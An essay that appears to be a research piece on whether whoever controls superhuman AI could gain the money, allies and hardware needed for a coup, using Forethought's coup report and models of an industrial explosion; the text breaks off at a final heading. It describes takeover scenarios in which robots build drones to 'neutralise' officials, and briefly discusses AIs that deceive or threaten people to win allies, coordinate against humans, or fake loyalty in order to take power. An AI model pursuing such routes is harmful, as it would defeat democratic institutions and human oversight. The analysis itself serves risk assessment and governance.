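# Could superhuman AI supply its controller with the money, allies and hardware they lack?

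## What a controller of strong AI would still lack

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that one person or a small group could use it to seize control of one or more countries. The AI they have in mind would outdo human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. But taking and holding power has always also required money, people to carry out orders, and weapons and factories, which cleverness alone has rarely supplied. It is an open question whether very strong AI could supply them, and whether it could do so before anyone stepped in.

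Suppose the founder of a small AI laboratory has a new model that is better than any specialist at law, finance, weapons engineering and political strategy, and that obeys only the founder. The laboratory has forty employees, several of whom would call a journalist if they heard of a plan to overthrow the government. It has enough cash for about a year, rents its computers, and owns no weapons or factories. The founder could use the model to produce an excellent plan for a coup within a day, but would have nobody to carry it out.

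The founder in this story is a *controller*, meaning the person or small group whose orders the AI follows. *Superhuman AI* means AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for gaining power and can run as very many fast copies. This definition is close to the one in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research institute Forethought on how a small group might take over a state. Such an AI may well know how to operate a robot army, but the controller still has to get the robots.

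### What inventors lack

Economists have studied a commercial version of this problem for decades. David Teece's 1986 paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation" explains why the firm that invents a product often loses the profits to other firms. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, uses the CAT scanner as a leading case. The British electronics firm EMI invented the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. It was a great advance in radiology, but it was far more complicated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so they needed training, support and servicing. EMI had none of these to offer, could not easily contract for them, and was slow to see that they mattered. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, built their own scanners, and by 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979 EMI's engineer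 Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another company.

EMI lacked *complementary assets*, the things besides a technology that its owner needs in order to profit from it or, in the political case, to gain power by it. Teece sorts them by how closely they depend on the invention. Generic assets, such as the ordinary machinery that makes running shoes, are on sale to anyone. The dependence runs one way for a specialized asset and both ways for a cospecialized one, as it did between Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it. An inventor can usually rent generic assets by contract. Specialized ones are harder to get, because their owner must invest in something that will be worthless if the deal falls through. Canon, for instance, joined Apple's laser printer project only after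 Apple had committed to buy a certain number of its copier engines.

How much this hurts the inventor depends on how easily others can copy the invention. If they can't, Teece argues, an inventor that starts with none of the necessary assets may still win, because it has time to build or buy them. If copying is easy, the advantage passes to whoever already owns the scarce assets, and in an extreme case those owners could take all the profit.

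*Exclusive access*, a situation in which a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else's, is the political counterpart of an ironclad patent. On this reading, it gives the controller time, not soldiers or factories, and the lead is worth whatever the controller can gather before it ends.

The analogy is imperfect, and the differences mostly hurt the controller. A distributor of medical equipment will deal with nearly anyone who pays, but a general or a judge may refuse because of what the controller intends to do, and no court will enforce a contract to overthrow the government. Canon risked some money on Apple's printer, whereas an officer who joins a failed coup risks prison or worse. EMI faced two competitors, but a controller may face a *counter-coalition* of rivals, firms and officials, possibly including those who command the police, who join forces to stop an actor whose power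 is growing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observes that an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring pilots, and he proposes asking what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful (quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). An asset is a limiting factor, or *binds*, when the lack of it stops the controller however capable the AI is.

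### Money, allies and hardware

Money is the most generic of the assets a controller needs. It buys inputs such as computing time, staff, parts, land and lawyers, but only when somebody is willing to sell.

Allies carry out orders. They include soldiers, the officials who process decrees and the engineers who keep the power on. They also give orders legitimacy, since most people obey a government because they think it has the right to rule, or at least because they expect everyone else to obey. The political theorist Hannah Arendt held that a lone man without supporters never has enough power to use violence successfully (quoted in Perpetrator Studies Network, 2024).

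A coup may need only a few active allies, but it also depends on passive ones. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the Forethought report, discussed this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh treats a military coup as an attempt to make every soldier expect it to succeed. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades or end up on the losing side, so plotters seize the radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest would have preferred the old government, because the majority do not know they are a majority. Keeping power is harder. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that had the guns but needed everyone else to keep the country running, and that handed power back after discontent had spread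 through much of society.

Hardware means machines that act in the physical world, such as weapons, robots and factories, along with the data centres and power plants that support them. It is used to apply force and produce goods.

These three assets overlap with an older scheme from sociology, the four sources of power in Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power*. Mann defines power as "the capacity to get others to do things that they would otherwise not do". Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and shared values, and economic power from their need to produce and exchange goods. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff's guide to Mann's work, describes military power as organized physical violence and political power as the regulation of a territory, which covers making rules and settling disputes.

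Of Mann's four sources of power, money belongs to the economic one. Allies draw on the ideological source, which moves people to make sacrifices, and the political source, which gives some people offices that others recognize. Hardware belongs partly to the military source and partly to the productive side of the economic one. These matches are loose because all four sources are ways of organizing people. Rifles in a warehouse become military power only when somebody trains and pays people to carry them, unless the weapons can operate themselves.

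Mann insists that no single source of power can determine how a whole society is arranged. But holders of one kind of power can turn it into another. In Domhoff's account of late medieval Europe, money, allies and hardware each helped rulers to get the others. Merchants who wanted protection and new markets lent kings the money to raise larger armies. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined infantry with spears beat mounted knights in a series of battles, and nobles who could no longer defend their own lands turned to the state for a standing army. After artillery that could destroy castles appeared, only states with large armies survived, and only states that had won the loyalty of lords and merchants could afford such armies.

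A controller with almost nothing would hope to *bootstrap*, which means using AI to gain a first asset and then using that asset to gain the next. For example, an AI might earn money by trading, spend it on hiring and lobbying, and use the resulting contacts to win a contract to build drones.

Two of Mann's observations suggest that a controller of strong AI would not easily gain the money, allies and hardware they lack. He describes economic change as slow and cumulative, and rarely as sudden as military change, so economic power, the easiest asset to start with, may be the slowest to build on. He also argues that science has enormously increased what humanity can do while giving scientists little power over anyone. Physicists made nuclear weapons possible, but the people who already held political, military and economic power took charge of them. This is probably the best historical reason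 to doubt that intelligence alone leads to rule, but it is weaker than it looks if AI can make other people unnecessary, which the physicists could not do.

### Acquisition and substitution

A controller who lacks an asset can either acquire it or substitute for it. *Acquisition* means obtaining the asset, such as by hiring engineers, winning over officers or buying a factory. *Substitution* means removing the need for it, such as by having AI rather than engineers write software, or by sending autonomous drones instead of soldiers.

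In a passage from "On Violence" reprinted in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Arendt writes that even a totalitarian ruler depends on secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers, which no one could then build, could change this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei makes much the same point about present-day autocrats, who need humans to carry out their orders and are therefore limited by what those humans are willing to do.

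Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. He said this was because the weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the state and loyal to it, and because a country buys from several suppliers, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant supplier of military AI would not need other suppliers to join it.

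Substitution, however, tends to replace one shortage with another. A controller who replaces soldiers with robots needs fewer allies but far more hardware, which takes money and willing suppliers. The controller stops needing other people entirely only when machines can also mine the materials for new machines, build them and repair them. Until then, somebody has to sell the controller the first robots, so even a plan to replace people with machines has to start with acquiring hardware from others.

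### Three starting positions

How much a controller must acquire depends on who the controller is.

| | Head of an AI company | Head of state or senior official | Outsider with a copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest AI** | Has it first | Must get it from a developer | Has a copy that soon falls behind |
| **Money** | Revenue and investors' capital, with a board and auditors watching | Public budgets, within legal limits | Little |
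| **Allies** | Staff and users, but no authority over the public | Officials and soldiers who already follow lawful orders | Few or none |
| **Hardware** | Data centres, but no armed force | Army and police | Whatever is for rent or open to theft |

A company head and a head of state each lack roughly what the other has. Davidson told AXRP that a company has exclusive access to its own newest models by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in their development to get it. But a head of state can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and make a legal argument for it. A company that wanted the same obedience would have to hide it in the systems it sold, and someone might find it five years later.

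Amodei ranks AI companies below governments as a danger for a similar reason. The companies have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He writes that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or look very suspicious. He runs an AI company and so has an interest in the ranking, but the gap he describes is real.

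A head of state lacks people who will obey illegal orders. Davidson notes that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. Replacing them with machines that obey one person would provide the missing obedience, and he thinks this could work without a brilliant AI strategist because the strategy is obvious. A general or a minister is in a similar but weaker position, since they control only part of the state apparatus and a superior can dismiss them.

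Davidson was much less sure that exclusive access to superhuman AI would be enough without loyal machines already in place. He said the obvious use of that access would be to ask the AI how to get them there. He also suggested that a cluster of automated factories, perhaps under cover of a military research project, could quickly turn out superior drones, but said this depends on accepting the more science-fictional claims about what superhuman AI could do. Either way, the controller would still need an institution's hardware or a factory.

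The outsider lacks the most. If someone steals or downloads a model, its makers still have it and can run it on more chips and keep improving it. Amodei notes that countries with large data centres but no leading AI developer can run frontier AI at scale, but that this does not let them advance it. The outsider lacks even the data centres. In Teece's terms, the outsider has an easily copied technology but no complementary assets, a position in which inventors usually lose. Obscurity helps somewhat, because nobody audits a person they don't know about. Still, Amodei expects that attempts to seize power will more likely come from larger and more established actors, and judging by assets alone, that seems right.

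### Speed, scale and visibility

Using AI to acquire money, allies and hardware works only if the controller gathers enough of them before others notice and respond. Evidence on whether AI could supply these assets therefore has to address speed, scale and visibility together.

How fast a controller could acquire what they lack depends on *doubling time* and *lead time*. Doubling time is how long a stock of money, robots or factories takes to double. Turning $1 million into $1 billion takes about ten doublings, which means ten months if the money doubles every month and ten years if it doubles every year. Lead time is how long a physical asset takes to arrive after someone orders it or starts building it. However fast the money grows, a controller would still have to wait two years for a factory with a two-year lead time, unless the AI can find a quicker way to build.

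The scale of force needed depends on the opponent. A few loyal battalions might take a capital if its other troops stay in barracks, but they would not defeat an army that had decided to fight. A controller would need still more force if the defenders also had strong AI.

Visibility is the hardest to judge. Forethought's report calls building a serious military force today "inherently slow and visible", and hiring, borrowing and ordering machinery all leave traces. But observers can stop the controller only if they understand what they see early enough and have the authority and nerve to act. A company can grow enormous in full view because growing is legal, and a president who fills the army with obedient machines may have a respectable argument for every step.

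## The argument that intelligence can be turned into everything else

Humans built cities because they were more intelligent than other animals, not stronger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) credits Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine to a loose cluster of abilities that he calls intelligence, including planning, learning, communicating and cooperating. He adds that human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit. If our ancestors started with almost nothing and turned intelligence into money, armies and factories, a far more intelligent system might do the same, and much faster.

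Applied to a controller with superhuman AI, the argument has seven premises:

1. AI can surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for gaining power.
2. Its owner can run very many copies of it at once.
3. The copies obey the controller, and nobody else has anything comparable.
4. Their work can bring in large sums of money.
5. Money and good designs can quickly produce machines that act in the physical world.
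6. Those machines, together with AI staff, can replace the soldiers and employees whose cooperation the controller would otherwise need.
7. The controller gets through all of this before others step in.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain has about a 21% chance. That would still be alarming for a coup in a major country, but it is much lower than 80%. The odds are better for controllers who can skip steps, such as a head of state who already has an army and a budget. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in an argument that AI could cause human extinction likewise needs its own evidence, and that exceptional performance on a cognitive task is evidence for only one step.

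### Who gains the power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, summarizes him as claiming that a system sufficiently more intelligent than all others will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead large enough for world domination, and that it will probably get that lead if its intelligence grows explosively. Bostrom also lists "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking, manipulating people, generating wealth and designing weapons. In his thought experiment, which *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) retells, an AI ordered to make paper clips might first raise money by predicting the stock market and then build factories with the money. *Don't Fear the Reaper* objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that can be measured, which makes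 it hard to say how much intelligence it would take to get an army.

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI would not need superpowers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies through promises, deception or threats. They could set up an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build robots and weapons. Because a human ally would officially own the property, the authorities might struggle to detect the danger.

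Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that an AI would need anything like a population, but think it could have one almost immediately. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they point out that a company can copy a trained AI in minutes, while a new human takes decades to raise. They argue that the AI could use existing computers, robots and DNA laboratories to build better ones until it no longer needed human-made equipment. They add that humans built an industrial civilization starting from the savannah, and an AI would start with factories already in place. The comparison is less helpful for judging how fast an AI could do this, since humans took tens of thousands of years and needed the cooperation of billions of people.

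Bostrom, Karnofsky, and Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with AI that pursues its own goals. Forethought's April 2025 report on coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI controlled by a human. Much of the reasoning about money and factories applies in both cases, but having a human in control matters in two ways.

A human controller can legally own property, open a bank account, sign a lease and found a company, while Karnofsky's AIs would have to find an ally to provide that kind of cover. But unlike those AIs, a human controller has no reason to expect help from everyone else's AI. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power, in which many companies and governments have AI, is a reasonable objection to many frightening stories. He thinks the objection fails in his own story because AIs all over the world, including those that humans were counting on for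 help, would coordinate against humans. If the controller is human, the Pentagon's AI would presumably work for the Pentagon, so the controller has to be far ahead of it.

### Five to fifty billion workers

The claim about numbers is the easiest to check. According to a diagram in Forethought's report, one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent AI by 2030. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times the average American worker's 1,800 or so. Together the copies would equal about 5 to 50 billion workers, which at the upper end is several times the number of people alive.

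The report's notes give a much wider range, from 5 million to 50 billion. The reason is that nobody knows how much computation a human brain performs. The notes use estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ basic arithmetic operations per second, a ten-thousandfold spread, and the number of copies is the project's total computing power divided by that figure. The two ends of the range fit together if the project has about 10²³ operations per second to spend:

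| Operations per second to match one brain | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

The headline figure of 5 to 50 billion covers only the two most favourable rows. For comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, though they doubt that one instance is much like one person.

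Besides a favourable estimate for the brain, the arithmetic assumes that:

- by 2030, AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does;
- a single project can afford all that computing power, and the controller can take it away from paying customers;
- the copies never sit idle waiting for data, parts, approvals or one another;
- an extra worker is worth as much as the previous one, even when there are already billions.

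The last assumption is the weakest. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, and many jobs can't be split into a billion parts. A military campaign needs perhaps a few thousand good planners, and a million more would mostly check the first group's work.

But the argument holds even if the estimates are cut heavily. Forethought cites an estimate that about 20 million full-time equivalents work in research and development worldwide. Even the bottom row of the table, at 5 million worker-equivalents, is a quarter of that. Forethought also cites a finding that a worker three standard deviations above the median is about 25 times as productive. If every copy were that good, the 5 million would do the work of 125 million ordinary workers.

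The controller could also run fewer copies of the AI at a higher speed. By the report's estimate, an AI that thinks ten times faster than a human and never sleeps does 30 human working days of work in 24 hours. With a fixed stock of chips, running the AI ten times faster means running a tenth as many copies.

So a controller at a leading AI company could plausibly command more skilled thinking than any government employs today. However, the arithmetic measures only the amount of labour, not what it could achieve.

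### From revenue to a drone force

Forethought's answer is a scenario in which a company's AI systems take over the work of developing AI, and progress accelerates. The systems learn to do other mental work and then physical work, replace all of the company's employees, and invent years' worth of technology in months. The company takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones that "neutralise" key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

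The money would come from replacing paid workers. The world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of everything it produces, and Forethought reasons that a similar share could go to AI once AI does most jobs better. Knowledge workers are only 20–30% of the workforce but earn more than manual workers, so replacing them alone might bring in tens of trillions. Revenue would start much lower because firms need time to adopt AI, but investors could pay for the factories in the meantime in the hope of later profits. This assumes that AI companies could keep their prices near the wages they replace. Competition from companies with similar models would push prices down, so earning trillions depends on the same exclusive access to advanced AI as the coup does.

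The scenario appears in the report's section on the rapid, secret build-up of military force, but most of it happens in public. Customers buy a product, investors buy shares, and the company buys land and machines. Only the final switch from ordinary goods to weapons has to be a surprise. According to the report, it would be riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build a hidden army directly. The report predicts opposition to such a company, but notes that antitrust cases often take years, that American law permits a monopoly that does not behave anti-competitively, and that subsidiaries and allied firms can disguise a company's size. Its precedent is Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution funded conquests around the world. However, British power was spread over thousands of firms and the people who ran their machines, whereas one man controls the company in the scenario.

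*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an economic model of the paper-clip story, helps show where such a climb could stall. The AI in the model spends resources on becoming more powerful, whether through clever trading or violence, and can take whatever weaker agents own. It must first take enough from weaker agents to fund the power it needs to overcome stronger ones, so its first step has to be free. Let *c(s)* be the cost of reaching power *s*, and let *R(s)* be everything that agents weaker than *s* own. An AI at level *s* can climb to a higher level *t* only if *R(s)* is at least *c(t)*. The climb stops when *R(s)* is too small to cover the cost of any higher level.

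The obvious difficulty for a controller is getting from being very rich to being able to defeat a state. The chief executive in Forethought's scenario manages this because customers and investors give him money willingly, so he doesn't have to overpower anyone. He already owns the factories by the time the government moves against him. Someone who starts with a copied model and a small bank balance doesn't have that income and would have to build up their first resources step by step.

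The story is weakest on hardware. It depends on factories going up quickly, robots building more robots in months rather than years, and a plant for household machines switching to drones before a court order arrives. It also leaves largely unexplained how the new ruler would then run a country of millions of people, whom thousands of drones cannot watch individually.

### Doing without allies

Forethought's most distinctive claim is that the chief executive in this scenario needs no supporters. In the report, obedient robots replace soldiers, and AI also replaces everyone else who could refuse an order. AI systems take over from civil servants, who might otherwise delay the work or tell the press. Strikes lose their force when machines can do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually replace even the people who helped with the coup, leaving nobody to bargain with. Full automation would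 also help with secrecy, because a weapons programme without human staff has no potential whistleblowers.

The force need not be large. The report cites coups in which 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers took power in Ghana in 1981. But these forces won because other troops stayed out of it, and a controller with a few thousand drones would also need the rest of the army to stay out unless the drones could defeat it. Machines can replace active helpers early, but the controller will still need other people to stand aside until the machines could win even if those people resisted, which may take far more hardware.

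A company could replace much of its staff with AI without alarming anyone, because layoffs are ordinary business. But the last engineers to leave would know a great deal about what the systems could do and who controlled them.

A controller without human allies would depend entirely on the AI's obedience. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, raised this with Davidson. An executive who is 95% sure that an AI is loyal still faces a 5% chance that it is pretending and will take power for itself. Since the heads of AI companies already seem to live comfortably, Filan thought many would find the risk unattractive. Davidson was not convinced, because he expects companies to accept the risk anyway and release such systems widely. He did agree that a plotter would want to deploy the AI faster than competitors did, and that a company worried about disloyal AI might hesitate to do this. The risk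 would presumably deter cautious people most, and they are not the people most likely to attempt a coup.

### Capability and power

The best-known general objection comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which treats AI as comparable to earlier general technologies. A diagram in the essay compares two causal chains. In the superintelligence view, as dkalish describes it in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, more capable models become more powerful almost automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and look for safety in the institutions, incentives and rules that lie between capability and power.

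In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from developing it into products and from diffusion, in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it will be useful.

In its strongest form, the objection is that power consists largely of other people's permission. An AI with a perfect trading strategy earns nothing without a brokerage account, and its missile design is useless until someone with a factory agrees to build it. Brokers, banks, landlords, regulators and parts suppliers each decide whether to deal with the controller, and no amount of intelligence compels them to agree. Better models do not refute this. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published on their website, AI as Normal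 Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Their thesis concerns the many steps between what AI can do and what it changes, so the strength of a particular model is little evidence for or against it.

Critics have disputed how slow the chain is rather than whether it exists. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that safety worries will hold back the use of advanced AI for decades and that AI progress has strict "speed limits". dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to wear down the obstacles.

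The critics are probably right that permissions are easier to get than the objection implies, because people grant them when they profit from it. Slow adoption also matters less to a controller who uses the AI privately, for planning or weapons design, than to one who must sell it to millions of firms, though it would still reduce the trillions of revenue in Forethought's scenario. The objection is also weaker against a human than against an AI acting alone. The head of a large company already has accounts, lawyers and suppliers, and nobody would think it odd if the company bought a factory. The objection still applies in full to weapons and soldiers, which almost nobody is allowed to supply to a private person.

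### Where more thinking stops helping

Even a controller with every permission may gain less and less from extra intelligence, because experiments are slow and people are unpredictable.

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with eight spent on design and two spent waiting for tests. If AI does the design work a hundred times faster, the programme takes 2.08 years. If AI does it a thousand times faster, the programme takes 2.008 years, which saves less than another month. Faster design cannot bring the total below two years unless the AI also finds a way to test less or test faster.

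*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for this even though it argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It bases that forecast on total human research effort growing by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. But the speed-up would be greatest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, which researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, and smaller in particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Drone software looks more like the first group, while new engines, explosives and factory processes look more like the second. An AI could shorten the wait for these by simulating more and running many tests in parallel, if it had the equipment.

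Another obstacle is that people are unpredictable. A coup's success depends on what hundreds of officers expect one another to do on a particular morning, and they may not know this themselves until then. A superb strategist might raise the odds of success from 40% to 70%, but that would still leave a 30% chance of failure and no second attempt. Trading is much more forgiving, because a trader can place thousands of small bets and a slight edge on each adds up to a fortune. Intelligence should therefore turn into money more reliably than into political control.

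Political strategy may also be harder for AI to learn. Davidson told AXRP that he expects it to arrive later than skill at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Political moves play out through a complicated society, and their results appear slowly and are hard to trace to any one decision. History books contain some of the lessons, but developers would have to work to extract them. The first AI a controller gets may therefore be excellent at engineering but only fair at politics.

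Slow humans can also help the controller, because whoever is supposed to stop them depends on slow humans too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running at ten times its real speed. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In the United States, a key meeting on approving the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice. If a controller can build a factory in three months, a legislature that meets twice in that time is at a serious disadvantage. The outcome depends on whether the build-up, slowed by limits on thinking, is still faster than the response, slowed by limits on institutions.

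### Rivals with AI of their own

The most damaging objection to the argument is that other people will have strong AI too. Banks will use it to spot manipulation, armies to design defences, and intelligence services to look for this kind of plot. If both sides have the same AI, neither gains an advantage from it, and the side with more money, allies and hardware wins. The controller almost never has more of these, and so is in the position of Teece's inventor with an easily copied product.

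The main reply is that the controller would have exclusive access, and Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. Only a few organizations build frontier AI, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce their number. Once AI does AI research better than people, the leading project may widen its lead. Inside that project, a chief executive or an official could restrict the newest system to a few users, citing security. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on the governance of AI that companies use internally before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and, without proper oversight, begin to use it to consolidate their power.

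*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a nation that alone possessed superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison also gives a reason for doubt, because Cortés had better weapons but took the Aztec capital with the help of many thousands of indigenous allies and after smallpox had devastated the city. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect that fear of such a monopoly could lead rival leaders to take preventive action. If so, a visible lead would shorten the time its owner has to use it.

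A second, weaker reply is that two groups with the same model are still unequal if one has ten times the chips, because it can run ten times as many copies. This is why Forethought worries about concentrated computing power even where many people can use the model. But defenders can manage with fewer copies than the controller, because they need only enough good AI to recognize what is going on, along with the police and soldiers they already have. Running more copies is therefore unlikely on its own to make up for having no army, though a lead of several years in quality might.

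Developers can partly choose how long exclusive access lasts. Forethought recommends that they share their strongest planning systems with the public where possible, and otherwise with boards, employees, auditors and legislators from several parties, and that they log how executives use these systems. These measures would be a small burden on a company compared with the harm they prevent, but an executive who intended to seize power would be the person most inclined to drop them.

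Most of the other premises are empirical. Researchers can give an AI agent a budget and see whether it makes a profit, measure whether it persuades people to act, and test whether it can design or operate a robot. They can also model how fast machines might build more machines, and use public records to see how long factories take to build and how governments have reacted to powerful AI companies. An agent's success today is stronger evidence than its failure, because later systems will probably do better. If an agent loses money today, that does not show that a superhuman one would. The time it takes for concrete to set or to test an engine is a better guide to the future, since it depends much less on how clever the builder is.

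## Growth models of machines that build machines

A country that doubled its factories today would not double its output, because it would lack the workers to staff the new ones. If machines could do all the work of building and running other machines, that limit would disappear, and physical production could grow many times faster than it ever has. Researchers call this an *industrial explosion*. A controller with superhuman AI but little hardware would hope to start one, and two recent models give some idea of how long it would take. Both assume robots that can do any manual job, which today's robots can't do.

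### From guided workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, published a model in 2025 in which an industrial explosion has three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. They estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying the three gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly a tenfold rise in output. The doubling of manual workers is the least certain estimate, because many former office workers may not want factory jobs. Without that doubling, output would rise about sixfold.

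This stage can start early because it needs no new machines, but it helps little if the controller has few workers. A tenfold gain would give a laboratory with forty employees the manual output of only four hundred, though the same gain would be enormous for a country with millions of workers.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of robots would first double in on the order of a year. They base this partly on how long a dollar's worth of machinery and buildings takes to produce a dollar's worth of goods. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

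Growth would then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, the stock grows eightfold in three years, eightfold again in the next year and a half, and eightfold again in the next nine months. That is a 512-fold increase in five and a quarter years, which would take nine years at the initial growth rate.

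The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* Fruit flies show that a complicated machine can copy itself in days, but nobody knows how to build an industrial one that does, so a controller could not count on it.

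### A growth rate from a table of purchases

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time in a different way. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from *input-output tables*, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The method has a decent record. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to project US steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

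A toy economy with two goods shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Suppose that it makes only steel and machines, and that no people work in it. In a year, one machine can make either 20 tonnes of steel or 2 new machines, and each new machine uses up 10 tonnes of steel. New machines start work the following year. With 100 machines, the best plan is to put half on each job:

| | Steel industry | Machine industry |
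|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 50 | 50 |
| Steel used up in a year | 0 | 1,000 tonnes |
| Yearly output | 1,000 tonnes of steel | 100 machines |

The economy ends the year with 200 machines. If 80 machines made steel, the other 20 could build only 40 new machines, and 1,200 tonnes of steel would go unused. If only 20 made steel, they would make enough for 40 new machines. No split more than doubles the number of machines, so this economy's *von Neumann growth rate* is 100% a year. The term, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, means the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it puts all its output back into production.

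Growth is slower if machines wear out or go to other uses. If 10 of the original 100 wear out, the economy ends the year with 190 machines. If households take half of the new machines for their own use, it ends with 150. And if every machine needs a human operator, the economy can grow only as fast as its workforce, perhaps 1% a year.

For a real economy the same calculation takes one equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

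Here *x* lists the output of every industry. Per dollar of output, *A* gives the goods each industry uses up, *D* gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *K* gives the equipment and buildings it must hold. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* at which the equation has a solution with positive output in every industry. In the toy economy, *g* is 1.

Binder runs this calculation on the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries, after replacing all human workers with robots and computers. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. Converted from his growth rates, the doubling times are:

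| Obstacles included so far | Machines used as much as today | Machines used round the clock, as in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

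The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The result doesn't depend much on American data, since the average for other rich countries is similar. It also doesn't depend much on cheap robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the doubling time at today's level of use rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

The calculation estimates how fast an automated economy could grow but doesn't address whether anyone will build one. Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), wrote that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder thinks economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly betting against full automation.

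### Six weeks to pay for a robot

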